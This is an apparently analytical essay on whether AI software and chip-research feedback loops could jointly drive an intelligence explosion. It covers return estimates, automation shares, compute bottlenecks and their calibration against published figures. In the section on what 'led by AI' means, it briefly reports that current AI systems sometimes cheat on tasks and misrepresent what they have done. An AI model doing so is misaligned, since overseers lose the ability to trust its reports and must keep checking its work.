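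Training efficiency and running efficiency are also different quantities. The size of the AI workforce depends on the cost of running each AI researcher. Cheaper training affects it only indirectly, when a company uses the savings to train a better model or one that is cheaper to run. A chip that computes twice as much per dollar helps with both, so the distinction matters only for the software estimates. The effect may be small, since running efficiency in Tadepalli's data grew by 117% a year, compared with 99% for training efficiency in language models and 92% in vision models. Using any one of these three rates instead of the pooled rate would leave r_S between 1.07 and 1.36.

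The adjustment for capability makes more difference because it doubles each return it is applied to. With the adjustment, Davidson and Houlden's software return of 1.2 and Forethought's hardware return of 4 add up to 5.2. Without it, the returns are 0.6 and 2, which add up to 2.6. Adjusting only the hardware return gives 4.6, and adjusting only the software return gives 3.2. All four sums exceed 1, as does the hardware return alone. Adjusting only one return therefore distorts forecasts of speed but doesn't change whether the sum exceeds the threshold, at least before the discount for physical limits.

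A further mismatch makes the sum too low. Davidson and Houlden estimated r_S assuming a constant stock of computing power, and they made two of their reductions only because of that assumption. When chips improve too, researchers can run more experiments and explore new scales of hardware. Removing both reductions entirely would raise r_S from 1.2 to 2.8, but this is an upper estimate because it assumes that computing power would keep growing as fast as it has in recent years.

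### How far hardware returns would have to fall

Adding the two returns changes whether they exceed the explosion threshold only if r_H lies between 1 − r_S and 1. The table shows how far Forethought's value of 4 would have to fall to reach that range.

| r_S | Values of r_H for which only the pair accelerates | Fall from 4 before hardware needs software | Fall from 4 before the pair fails too |
|---|---|---|---|
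| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 75% | 87.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 to 1 | 75% | 95% |
| 1.0 | 0 to 1 | 75% | 100% |

If r_S is exactly 1, any positive return on chip research is enough for hardware and software together to accelerate. If r_S is 0.5, the return on chip research has to be much higher. If r_H fell steadily as chips approached their limits, hardware could accelerate on its own for the longer, first part of the explosion, and only the two together could accelerate in the last part.

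A fall of 75% is large but not absurd. If Nvidia's research spending is the right measure of effort, r_H starts at 2. Keeping only the 60% that represents thinking lowers it to 1.2, and reducing that by a third for falling returns, as Forethought does, leaves 0.8. Without the adjustment for capability, Davidson and Houlden's r_S is 0.6. Neither loop would then pass the threshold alone, but their sum would be 1.4. The sum rule was made for this case, but reaching it requires taking the lowest plausible reading of the chip data and leaving out the gain in capability. Including that gain would double r_H to 1.6 and r_S to 1.2, and either loop could then accelerate without the other.

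Partial automation can also leave the hardware loop below the explosion threshold on its own. With r_H at 4, this happens if AI performs less than a quarter of chip research, and the threshold can then be exceeded only by adding the software loop.

### How likely the pair is to accelerate

Forethought gives rough probabilities instead of a numerical sum. It estimates a 50% chance that the software loop can sustain accelerating progress by itself, a 65% chance for the hardware loop, and a 75% chance for the two together. These figures cover only what is technologically possible, and Forethought says regulation and other human obstacles would lower them.

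The 75% probability for the pair is surprisingly low. If the two returns were independent, the probability that both loops fall short of the threshold would be 50% × 35%, or 17.5%, leaving an 82.5% chance that at least one passes. The pair passes whenever either loop does, and it can also pass when neither does alone, so its probability would be higher than 82.5%. An estimate of 75% therefore makes sense only if the returns tend to be high or low together.

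The three probabilities set a minimum for that tendency. Since at least one loop passes in no more than 75% of cases, both must pass in at least 40% (50% + 65% − 75%), compared with 32.5% if they were independent. On Forethought's figures, the chance that the hardware loop is strong enough would rise from 65% to at least 80% if we learned that the software loop was strong enough, and fall to 50% or less if we learned that it was too weak.

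They also limit how often the sum rule changes the answer. The hardware loop alone accounts for 65 of the 75 percentage points. The case in which both loops are too weak alone but strong enough together gets at most the remaining 10, which also include any cases in which software passes and hardware doesn't.

Forethought gives two reasons for the correlation. The first is that extra computation might not make AI much more intelligent, which would weaken the loops that work through chips. The second is that extra intelligence might not help research much, perhaps because experiments or other practical constraints already hold back human researchers in many fields. That would weaken every loop. Forethought applies the first reason only to hardware, but Davidson and Houlden's calculation extends it to software, since they assume that more efficient training, like extra computation, produces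 better researchers. Without that improvement in researchers, r_S would fall from 1.2 to 0.6 and r_H from 4 to 2.

Errors in the historical data could have the opposite effect. If past software advances depended partly on better hardware, as Epoch AI suspects, analysts have credited software research with progress partly due to better chips. The true r_S would then be lower than estimated, and the benefit of better chips would be greater than r_H alone implies.

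Even a strong correlation doesn't fully explain the 75%. Davidson and Houlden assume that the software return could be up to three times higher or lower than its middle value, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If the hardware return has the same spread, Forethought's 50% corresponds to a middle value of 1.0 for r_S, and its 65% to about 1.4 for r_H. If the two returns were independent, their sum would exceed 1 about 98% of the time. If they were perfectly correlated, the sum would still exceed 1 about 90% of the time, because both returns would have to be less than half their middle values for it to fall below 1.

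Arriving at 75% requires giving substantial weight to worlds in which both returns are far below 1. Measurement error of the size that Davidson and Houlden allow would not make the returns that low, but a more fundamental mistake could, for example if extra thinking turned out to add little to research of any kind. In those worlds, adding the returns doesn't help, because both are small. Forethought likewise concludes that the correlation makes both very fast acceleration and no acceleration more plausible.

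## How much research must be automated to pass the joint threshold

Forethought's probabilities and the published values of r apply to loops in which AI does all the research. People still do much of it, and a partly automated loop is weaker than its r suggests. Cases where the two loops pass the threshold only together are rare under full automation, and are therefore much more common under partial automation.

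### Why a partly automated loop is weaker

In the model of Davidson and colleagues, research consists of many tasks, and people do the ones that AI doesn't. Suppose chip research has ten equally important tasks and AI performs two of them. If AI labour doubles while the human staff stays the same, work on those two tasks doubles and work on the other eight doesn't change. The model combines tasks by multiplying them, as in Joseph Zeira's 1998 model of automation, so total research effort is multiplied by 2^0.2, an increase of about 15%. A 1% increase in AI labour raises research effort by about 0.2%.

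With r_H = 5, that extra 0.2% of effort eventually makes chips 1% better, which raises AI labour by another 1%. The chip loop is then exactly at the threshold with only a fifth of its tasks automated. In general, a loop with automation share f contributes f × r, and the condition for software and chips together becomes

f_S × r_S + f_H × r_H > 1

Growth in the human research staff still speeds up progress, but like growth in spending, it comes from outside the feedback loops. It raises the growth rate without changing the threshold.

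Suppose r_S is 1, r_H is 5, and AI does half of software research and 15% of chip research. The software loop contributes 0.5 and the hardware loop 0.75. Either loop would fade on its own, but together they add up to 1.25, which is enough for progress to keep accelerating. With the software loop alone, AI would have to do all software research just to reach the threshold of 1.

The growth multiplier rises steeply near the threshold, so a little extra automation can have a large effect. For example, with half of software research automated, raising the automated share of chip research from 6% to 8% doubles the multiplier from 5 to 10.

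### The economic loop

The growth of spending on chips has so far come from outside the model. But if AI also helps to produce ordinary goods and services, then more AI labour means more output, and part of that output pays for more chips. Davidson and colleagues call this the economic feedback loop. The chip production loop belongs to it, because building factories is part of producing goods. Their full condition is

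f_Y + f_S × r_S + f_H × r_H + f_A × r_A / (1 − α) > 1

The variable f_Y is the share of tasks that AI performs in producing goods and services. The subscript A stands for general technology, which is everything outside AI software and chips that makes the economy more productive. Alpha (α) is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, such as machines and buildings, so 1 − α is the share that goes to workers.

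Dividing by 1 − α accounts for investment. In an economy where workers receive 60% of income and owners of capital receive 40% (α = 0.4), a 1% improvement in general technology first raises output by 1%. The economy invests part of the extra output, and its stock of machines and buildings also grows by 1%, which adds 0.4% to output. Investing part of that gain adds another 0.16%, and so on, for a total increase of 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67%. If the economy spends a constant share of its output on chips, it also buys about 1.67% more of them.

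Automated production has no such factor because two effects cancel. If AI performs 20% of production tasks, 1% more AI labour adds 0.2% to the economy's labour. Labour accounts for 60% of output, so output rises by 0.12% at first. Investment then multiplies the gain by 1.67, which brings it back to 0.2%.

If AI performed every production task (f_Y = 1), the economy would reach the threshold without any research. AI labour would produce the output used to pay for more AI labour, in constant proportion, so growth would be exponential. Any automated research would then make growth explosive. Under Davidson and colleagues' general condition, growth is explosive when a dollar spent on running AI models eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

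### The calibration

Davidson and colleagues set r_S at about 1, r_H at 5, r_A at 0.32 and the labour share at 0.6. They take the returns from Bloom and colleagues' study of research productivity and from 2024 work by Anson Ho and colleagues. The next table gives each sector's weight, which is what the sector would add to the sum if AI performed all its tasks.

| Sector | Weight | Part of the sum when AI performs the same share of tasks everywhere |
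|---|---|---|
| Production of goods and services | 1 | 13% |
| AI software research | 1 | 13% |
| Chip research | 5 | 66% |
| All other research | 0.53 | 7% |

A task in chip research therefore counts five times as much as one in production or software research, and more than nine times as much as one in general research, entirely because of the returns.

To reach the threshold, AI would have to perform about 100% of software research if it automated nothing else. Automating 20% of chip research alone would be enough, as would automating 17% of both software and chip research, or 13% of tasks across the whole economy. Davidson and colleagues add that automating 8% of tasks in every sector doubles the steady growth rate of output, and that at 13% no steady rate exists.

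The economic loop has a modest effect, lowering the required share from 17% to 13%. Without automated software or chip research, AI would have to perform about 65% of all other tasks to reach the threshold. The loop matters more when software research is already fully automated, because with r_S at exactly 1, any further automation takes the sum above the threshold. Davidson and colleagues simulate full automation of software research with 5% automation in the other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. With the weights in the table, those shares add up to 1.33, with 1 from software, 0.25 from chip research and about 0.08 from the rest of the economy.

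### How much rests on the hardware return

The figures of 20%, 17% and 13% depend on setting r_H at 5. In the previous estimates, measuring effort by Nvidia's research spending gave an r_H of 2, and further adjustments lowered it to 0.8. The table repeats the calculation with r_H at 2 and at 0.7, slightly below the lowest of those estimates, and leaves everything else unchanged.

| What AI automates | Share needed if r_H = 5 | If r_H = 2 | If r_H = 0.7 |
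|---|---|---|---|
| Software research only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chip research only | 20% | 50% | Full automation is not enough |
| Both, to the same extent | 17% | 33% | 59% |
| Every sector, to the same extent | 13% | 22% | 31% |

At r_H = 5, adding software to a partly automated chip loop lowers the required share of automated research only from 20% to 17%. At r_H = 0.7, chip research can't reach the threshold alone even if it is fully automated, but with software added, the required share is 59%. The sum rule is most useful if the hardware return is much lower than the calibration assumes, which is also when the threshold is hardest to reach.

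Equal automation in both fields is a convenient benchmark, but it is unlikely to happen. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work that AI takes over, because it is mostly digital, many of its results are easy to measure, and AI companies have better data on their own work than on anyone else's. If software research is automated first, partial automation of chip research could make up a remaining shortfall. Suppose AI did all software research but r_S were 0.8, so the software loop fell below the explosion threshold on its own. Automating 4% of chip research would then be enough at r_H = 5, and 10% at r_H = 2. Even at r_H = 0.7, 29% would be enough.

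### Weaknesses the economists acknowledge

Davidson and colleagues caution that their software data come from outside frontier AI, so the return to software research (r_S) inside the leading companies could be higher or lower. This uncertainty matters more when the return to hardware research (r_H) is low. At r_H = 5, the share of research that must be automated in both fields is 18% if r_S is 0.5 and 14% if r_S is 2. At r_H = 0.7, the shares are 83% and 37%.

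They also apply returns measured on human research to research by AI. Thousands of copies of one model might pursue the same ideas more often than thousands of people would, but they might also share results more easily and waste less effort. We can't tell from historical data which effect would be larger. If every return were half as high for AI as for people, the required share would rise from 17% to 33% for software and chips, and from 13% to 23% across the economy.

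The third problem is that the model counts some computing research twice. The estimate of r_A covers productivity growth in the whole economy, and part of that growth came from better computers and software. The error is small, because leaving out general research altogether would raise the required share across the economy only from 13% to 14%.

Each of these corrections matters less than either r_H or the decision to multiply tasks together. Multiplication rules out bottlenecks, in which the tasks left to people hold back everything else, but Davidson and colleagues consider them important. The 13% figure is best read as the requirement in an economy without such bottlenecks.

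### Where automation of AI research stands

The best public figure for software comes from Anthropic, which estimated that its Claude models led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies track how much of their research AI performs.

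The Chinese technology news site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated the tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. A task counts as "led" by AI if AI does most of it from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, and none of it was fully autonomous.

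The scale comes from Epoch AI, which has also listed more than sixty AI research tasks and rated how far current systems automate each one. Epoch AI based the list on a literature review and brainstorming, and calls it a first attempt.

If we take the 26% at face value as f_S and set r_S to 1, the software loop contributes 0.26 and the hardware loop must contribute the other 0.74. AI would need to perform about 15% of chip research if r_H is 5 and 37% if r_H is 2. If r_H is 0.7, even full automation of chip research would leave the sum slightly below 1.

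| Share of software research automated | Chip research needed if r_H = 5 | If r_H = 2 | If r_H = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 50% | Full automation is not enough |
| 26% | 15% | 37% | Full automation is not enough |
| 50% | 10% | 25% | 71% |
| 90% | 2% | 5% | 14% |

### Why "led by AI" is not the model's automation share

A task is automated in the model if more AI labour, without more people, means proportionally more of the task gets done. A task that Claude leads may not meet this test. If each piece of work needs an hour of human checking, ten times as much AI labour would create ten times as much checking for the same number of people. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done, so the checking can't be dropped. f_S at Anthropic was zero on a strict reading, which counts only fully autonomous work, and above 90%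 on the loosest reading, which counts all collaborative work. At r_H = 5, the share of chip research that must be automated is 20% on the strict reading and 2% on the loosest.

The model also weights each task by how much research progress depends on it. Deciding which experiment to run may matter far more than the many routine steps that follow. Work records and internal messages are a better guide to what staff do often than to what determines the pace of progress.

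AI also does work that nobody would have done without it. In an earlier survey, Anthropic found that 27% of its employees' work with Claude consisted of such tasks, including optional tools and exploratory projects too expensive to do by hand. If a team that does 100 hours of research a week has AI produce the equivalent of 35 more hours of charts and side projects, AI leads 26% of the team's work, although people still do every task they did before. Some of the new work may be valuable, but it doesn't relieve the shortage of labour on the original tasks.

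Estimates of automation depend heavily on what they measure. In the same survey, employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work, but most said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of it. Chan and colleagues report that AI was writing more than 80% of approved code at Anthropic by May 2026. But a company could have AI write all of its code and still depend on people to decide what the code should do.

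The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months probably also exaggerates the change in f_S. A task enters a category such as "led by AI" when AI's share of the work passes a cut-off. If AI does slightly more of many tasks that were already close to the cut-off, the index rises steeply while the amount of human work falls only a little.

Spending would be a better measure, because nobody would have to judge who led what. When tasks combine by multiplication, a company that gets the most research for its money spends a share f of its research labour budget on AI. If it spends $3 million on running AI researchers for every $7 million on human ones, f is 30%. Chan and colleagues want companies to disclose how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems, because estimates of r require those figures. The figures would also help to estimate f_S. The spending share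 could lag behind the true f, however, because companies may take time to adjust their budgets to what AI can do, and chips may be too scarce for them to buy as much AI labour as they want.

### What faster progress reveals about automation

The speed of research at AI companies might be a more direct test. METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic with unusual access to the company's internal evidence. It concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

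Such a doubling is compatible with almost any automation share. If crowding has no effect and the work on all other tasks stays the same, AI doubles the pace at a 26% automation share by putting about 14 times as much labour into the automated tasks as people did before. The multiple is four at a 50% share and about a thousand at 10%. The company may also have hired more people and bought more chips over the year, which would account for part of the increase.

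A doubling does not show that the loop has passed the threshold either, since automation temporarily boosts even a weak loop. To know whether the loop has passed it, an observer would have to see whether progress kept accelerating while the automated share of research stayed constant.

Outsiders can't yet check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

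Chan and colleagues, relying on work by Cunningham and colleagues, judge that the productivity gains from automation are not yet enough for an explosion from software alone, but that the newest systems are probably getting close. The two loops together may still exceed the threshold, because a software loop just below it needs only a small contribution from chips.

### The missing figure for chip research

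Evidence on f_H is much thinner, although chip research carries the largest weight in the calibration. Chan and colleagues say that AI is already aiding chip design and cite AlphaChip, a Google system that determines where a chip's components go. Placement is one of many design tasks, and design is only part of chip research. Chip research also includes developing manufacturing processes and the machines used in them, and AlphaChip provides no evidence about either.

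Chip designers have also used software for decades, and Chan and colleagues point out that better chips have long made those tools better. This complicates the meaning of f_H. The estimate of r_H attributes all past progress in chips to research spending, including the part that came from running design tools on faster computers. Suppose such tools performed 10% of chip research throughout the period covered by the data, and that spending on them grew as fast as other research spending. The true r_H would then be 3.3 instead of 5, and the hardware loop alone would need an automation share of 30%. The tools already provide 10 of those 30 percentage points, so new AI systems would have to add the other 20. The calibration's 20% is therefore the share that AI must take over beyond what the older tools already did.

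Forethought assumes that thinking accounts for only 60% of the inputs to chip research. If so, AI that only thinks can't raise f_H above 60%, and automating 20% of chip research means automating a third of the thinking. With software research 26% automated, the required 15% of chip research is about a quarter of the thinking, and the 37% required at r_H = 2 is more than 60% of it.

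## Compute for experiments as a second link between the loops

AI researchers can propose new training methods quickly, but they need chips to train models and find out which methods work. Better software lets more AI researchers run on the same chips. If it doesn't also let them run more experiments, a software loop on fixed chips is weaker than its measured r suggests.

Experiments already use most of the computation in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research computation in 2024 on experiments and 10% on the final training runs of its models. Small experiments can't always replace large ones. A 2026 Epoch AI essay on software progress quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. According to the essay, training a model to reason would plausibly have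 achieved little with one as small as GPT-2.

### How much weaker the software loop becomes

The simplest way to include experiments is to give them an exponent of their own in Jones's law:

research effort = (experiment compute)^e × (AI labour)^(1 − e)

Here e is the compute share in software research. If e is two thirds, doubling both AI labour and experiment compute doubles research effort, but doubling AI labour alone raises it by only 26%. With a fixed stock of chips, the strength of the software loop is (1 − e) × r_S, so at this value of e, r_S would have to exceed 3 for the loop to accelerate.

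Ho and Whitfill estimate that e is two thirds, based on compute's share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute's share was 59%. The share rises to about 75% if they count only research staff, include their equity, and define research spending more broadly. Ho and Whitfill use the average of the two figures. This is consistent with a separate estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. However, a spending share equals e only if companies can buy as much of each input as they want. If good researchers are harder to hire than chips are to rent, researchers' share of spending understates their contribution, and this estimate of e is too high.

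Ho and Whitfill then estimate r_S from continuously compounded growth rates at OpenAI since late 2022. OpenAI's spending on compute grew by 1.3 a year (a factor of 3.7) and its staff by 0.85 (a factor of 2.3). Weighting these by two thirds and one third gives 1.15 for total research effort. Training efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year (a factor of 3), so r_S is 1.1 / 1.15, or 0.96. If the number of chips is fixed, r_S falls to a third of that, 0.32.

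They apply the same threefold cut to their estimates from paper counts. The return falls from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for vision. Even the top of the language-model range falls from 3.21 to 1.07. Davidson and Houlden cut their estimate by only a quarter to allow for the same problem. Much of the disagreement about a software explosion is over the size of this correction.

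### The joint test with experiments included

Better chips enlarge the AI workforce that does software research. They also allow more experiments, which better software may not do, so the hardware loop has a second link to the software loop.

The test below is derived from two standard equations, Jones's law and the definition of AI labour, and does not come from a published paper. Let c be the share of chip research that AI labour can drive, so that 1% more AI labour raises chip research effort by c per cent, with human staff and equipment held constant. As before, g is the growth of AI labour and n is the growth of spending on chips. The derivation assumes that experiments get a constant share of all computation.

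growth of chip quality = c × r_H × g

growth of experiment compute = n + c × r_H × g

growth of software quality = r_S × [(1 − e) × g + e × (n + c × r_H × g)]

AI labour grows at the sum of spending growth, chip growth and software growth. Adding these and collecting the terms in g gives

g = n × (1 + e × r_S) / (1 − [(1 − e) × r_S + c × r_H + e × c × r_S × r_H])

No steady rate exists once the part in square brackets reaches 1, so the pair accelerates if

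(1 − e) × r_S + c × r_H + e × c × r_S × r_H > 1

The first two terms are the strengths of the separate loops. The third represents the new link, in which AI labour improves chips, the chips provide compute for experiments, and the experiments improve software. When e = 0 and c = 1, the test reduces to the plain sum rule.

Suppose r_S is 1.5, e is two thirds and c × r_H is 0.4. The software loop then has a strength of 0.5, the hardware loop has a strength of 0.4, and the third term adds another 0.4 (2/3 × 1.5 × 0.4), for a total of 1.3. Without the third term, the total would be 0.9, just below the threshold of 1. The pair accelerates because better chips relieve the shortage of experiments that was holding the software loop back.

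Tracing a 1% improvement in chips through the system confirms this. Software research gets 1% more AI labour and 1% more experiments, so software improves by the full 1.5%, while chips improve by 0.4%. In the next round, AI labour is up 1.9% but experiment compute only 0.4%, so software gains a further 1.35% and chips 0.76%. AI labour then rises by 2.1%, 2.7% and 3.2%, and each round's increase settles at about 1.23 times the previous one. The 1.3 indicates whether the pair passes the threshold but, unlike the total in the plain sum rule, isn't the growth factor from one round to the next.

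In the extreme case where experiments are everything and e is 1, the test becomes

c × r_H × (1 + r_S) > 1

AI labour then does not directly improve software, and the software loop has no strength of its own. Software still matters because each improvement in chips allows more experiments, which improve software further. With r_S at 1.5 and c × r_H at 0.4, the two loops together are exactly at the threshold.

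The table gives the smallest hardware contribution, c × r_H, that makes the pair accelerate.

| r_S | No experiments needed (e = 0) | e = 1/3 | e = 2/3 | Experiments only (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | Software is enough | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 2.0 | Software is enough | Software is enough | 0.14 | 0.33 |

With Ho and Whitfill's r_S of 0.96, chips have to contribute 0.42 to reach the explosion threshold. Ignoring compute for experiments would put the required contribution at only 0.04. Adding the hardware term to the corrected software figure of 0.32 would put it at 0.68, which is too high because the 0.32 assumes that chips stay fixed.

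In the simulation where Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and 5% of everything else, the same test lowers the sum from 1.33 to 0.88 if e is two thirds, and the explosion disappears. Automating a little over 6% of the other sectors would bring it back. If software research needed no experiments, any automation of those sectors would be enough.

### Can AI labour replace experiments?

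Fixed exponents correspond to an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough good thinking about which experiments to run can make up for having few of them. Below 1, they are complements, and adding researchers to a fixed number of experiments raises the pace of progress only up to a ceiling.

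*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions that a software explosion on fixed chips must meet in each case. The right-hand column extends these conditions to the hardware and software loops together, using the test above.

| Elasticity | Software alone accelerates if | Software and hardware together accelerate if |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | r_S > 1 | r_S + c × r_H > 1 |
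| Exactly 1 | (1 − e) × r_S > 1 | (1 − e) × r_S + c × r_H + e × c × r_S × r_H > 1 |
| Below 1 | Ideas get easier to find | c × r_H × (1 + r_S) > 1 |

Whitfill and Wu find the bottom row's condition for software alone fairly implausible, because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers is enough for an explosion. The joint condition in that row is demanding but not unusual. In the long run AI labour outgrows the experiments, so the experiments alone determine the rate of progress, which is the case where e is 1. Strong complementarity therefore almost rules out an explosion from software alone but leaves a joint one possible.

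Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Computation became far cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies spent a shrinking share of their budgets on staff. If the two were complements, that share should have grown to keep people from becoming the bottleneck. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, well into the range of substitutes.

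The second version replaces raw computation with the number of near-frontier experiments, those comparable in size to the largest training runs. These runs have grown enormously, so each experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, and the shift of budgets towards computation now looks like an attempt to relieve a bottleneck. The elasticity is estimated at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

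The two results are on opposite sides of 1, each by more than twice its standard error (0.66 and 0.42, after allowing for errors in the data). So the choice of version matters more than noise in the numbers. But there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and no company published how much compute it used for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn this could badly distort the second version's result, because it amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

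The second version also weakens the new link between the loops. If a company uses better chips to enlarge its training runs in proportion, it can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. The third term of the joint test then drops out, and the total in the example with strengths of 0.5 and 0.4 stays at 0.9. Nobody has established whether experiments must grow along with frontier training runs. Chan and colleagues regard this as the open question about compute, since the limited data seem to rule out a software explosion if experiments must grow in this way. A company could keep its training runs at a constant size and use the new chips for experiments, but it would give up the gains from training larger models.

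### Davidson's replies

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that economists' usual estimates exaggerate how much limited compute would slow software progress. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in other parts of the economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, and one study of American manufacturing found 0.7. If AI research had a similar elasticity, and thinking and computation were equally important at the start, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about sixfold. Davidson thinks a ceiling below tenfold is implausible because such researchers could do so much by designing better experiments, stopping bad ones early and optimising every part of the training process.

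He also points out that the usual estimates come from adding workers, not from making workers smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how many times faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, and their median answer was six. The guess covers only abilities within the human range, but factory data have no bearing on it.

He answers the argument from near-frontier experiments with historical evidence. Over about ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computation, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell, yet software progress did not slow. The equations strengthen this reply, because if those experiments had been the limiting input, even a constant number of them could have sustained a steady rate of software improvement only if ideas weren't getting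 harder to find. A commenter under the post objects that the worldwide count may mislead, because a single company that spends a hundred times more on each model can still spend half its budget on hundreds of experiments at a thousandth of the scale.

He also replies that the real input to research is experiments, not computation. Doubling software efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs to research would then grow as software improves, which seems to remove the bottleneck altogether.

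With fixed exponents, however, this reply changes less than it seems to. If past software progress reduced the compute each experiment needed, OpenAI's research effort grew faster than one would estimate from its spending and staff. Its experiments would have grown at a rate of 2.4 a year (1.3 from spending and 1.1 from efficiency) and its research effort at 1.88, which makes r_S only 0.58. On fixed chips the software loop would keep all of that strength, so it would rise from 0.32 to 0.58, still below the threshold. The hardware contribution needed for a joint explosion is 0.42 either way. In Jones's law, needing less compute per experiment has the same effect as ideas being easier to find, and an r estimated from history already includes that effect. The reply has more force if labour and experiments are complements, because the number of experiments, and with it the ceiling on progress,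 would no longer be fixed.

Davidson's best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, which is close to fixed exponents but slightly on the side of complements. He concludes that compute is unlikely to stop a software explosion early on but could well do so later. The table uses the lower end of his range and starts from equal importance (e = 0.5). The last column gives the hardware contribution the two loops would need if r_S were 1.5.

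| AI labour relative to experiment compute | Research effort from the extra AI labour | Compute share (e) | Hardware contribution needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 10 times | 2.8 times | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| 100 times | 6 times | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 times | 10 times | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 100,000 times | 20 times | 0.91 | 0.37 |

The compute share rises as AI labour becomes abundant. A software loop that needs an r_S of 2 at the start needs 5 once AI labour has grown a thousandfold. It could therefore take off on existing chips and then stall well before the five orders of magnitude of growth at which Davidson expects the bottleneck to become serious. The hardware requirement also rises, but it never exceeds 0.40. Davidson puts the chance of at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware, at 10% to 40%.

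### Hardware counted twice

Software has improved while experiment compute was growing very fast, so dividing software growth by the growth in researchers attributes to the researchers everything the extra experiments contributed. For OpenAI, dividing software growth of 1.1 by staff growth alone gives an r_S of 1.29, enough for an explosion without better chips. Counting both staff and experiment compute gives 0.96. Tadepalli also divides by headcount and states that the model leaves out bottlenecks in experiment compute. Even the lower return of 0.8, which counts compute as an input, would fall to about 0.27 with chips held fixed.

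Adding r_H to the uncorrected software return of 1.29 counts some computation twice. That return already includes the benefit of past growth in computation, and r_H adds the benefit of future growth. Most of the past growth came from higher spending. OpenAI's spending on compute rose 3.7-fold a year, while GPUs became only about 28% more cost-effective. A forecast based on 1.29 requires either spending to keep rising at that pace or chips to improve several times faster than they have.

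Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring research effort as the average growth of staff, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers, weighted by what companies spend on each. They found no public data on the compute that runs AI researchers. Total research spending, adjusted for prices, would also work, but no standard price index fits a budget in which compute gets cheaper every year and salaries don't. Ho and Whitfill's figure for compute has this weakness because it comes from spending. If each dollar bought 28% more computation every year, their r_S would be 0.84 instead of 0.96.

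Larger training runs may have contributed even more directly. In experiments described in the Epoch AI essay, a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computation than an older kind of network at a small scale, and 26 times less at a scale 30 times larger. Extrapolating to the largest runs gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times. If the trend holds that far, measured efficiency would have kept rising as companies built bigger models, even if researchers had invented nothing new. But the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude and rests on small experiments, and the essay notes that capabilities improved in the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Better training data would explain that improvement more easily than larger runs would.

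The essay also argues that software has been improving about tenfold a year, rather than the threefold that most estimates of r_S assume. With Ho and Whitfill's other inputs, that would double r_S to 2.0. The software loop on fixed chips would then have a strength of 0.67, still below the threshold, and the two loops together would need only 0.14 from hardware to reach it. The essay's author still doubts there will be a software explosion, expecting strong compute bottlenecks.

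Attributing more of the progress to chips and less to researchers weakens the software loop much more than it weakens the two loops together, because the reduction in r_S is counted as an added benefit of better chips. The table again uses threefold progress a year and varies the share from larger training runs. It assumes that companies would keep using better chips for larger runs and that the gains carry over to running AI researchers.

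| Past software gains due to larger training runs | r_S | Software loop on fixed chips | Hardware contribution needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Half | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |

If larger runs produced all the past gains, a software explosion on fixed chips would be impossible, and a joint explosion would need a hardware contribution about 30% larger than if larger runs had produced none of those gains.

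### How much of chip research AI labour can drive

Every hardware term in the joint test is multiplied by c. Chip researchers have to build test structures, run them through machines and measure the results. These physical experiments limit c the way unautomated tasks limit the automation share.

Forethought's figure of 60% for thinking would cap c at 0.6. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests an exponent of 0.7 for research across the economy, because salaries make up about 70% of research spending. The 0.7 figure isn't specific to chips, and it is probably too high for thinking alone, since some of those salaries pay for hands-on lab work.

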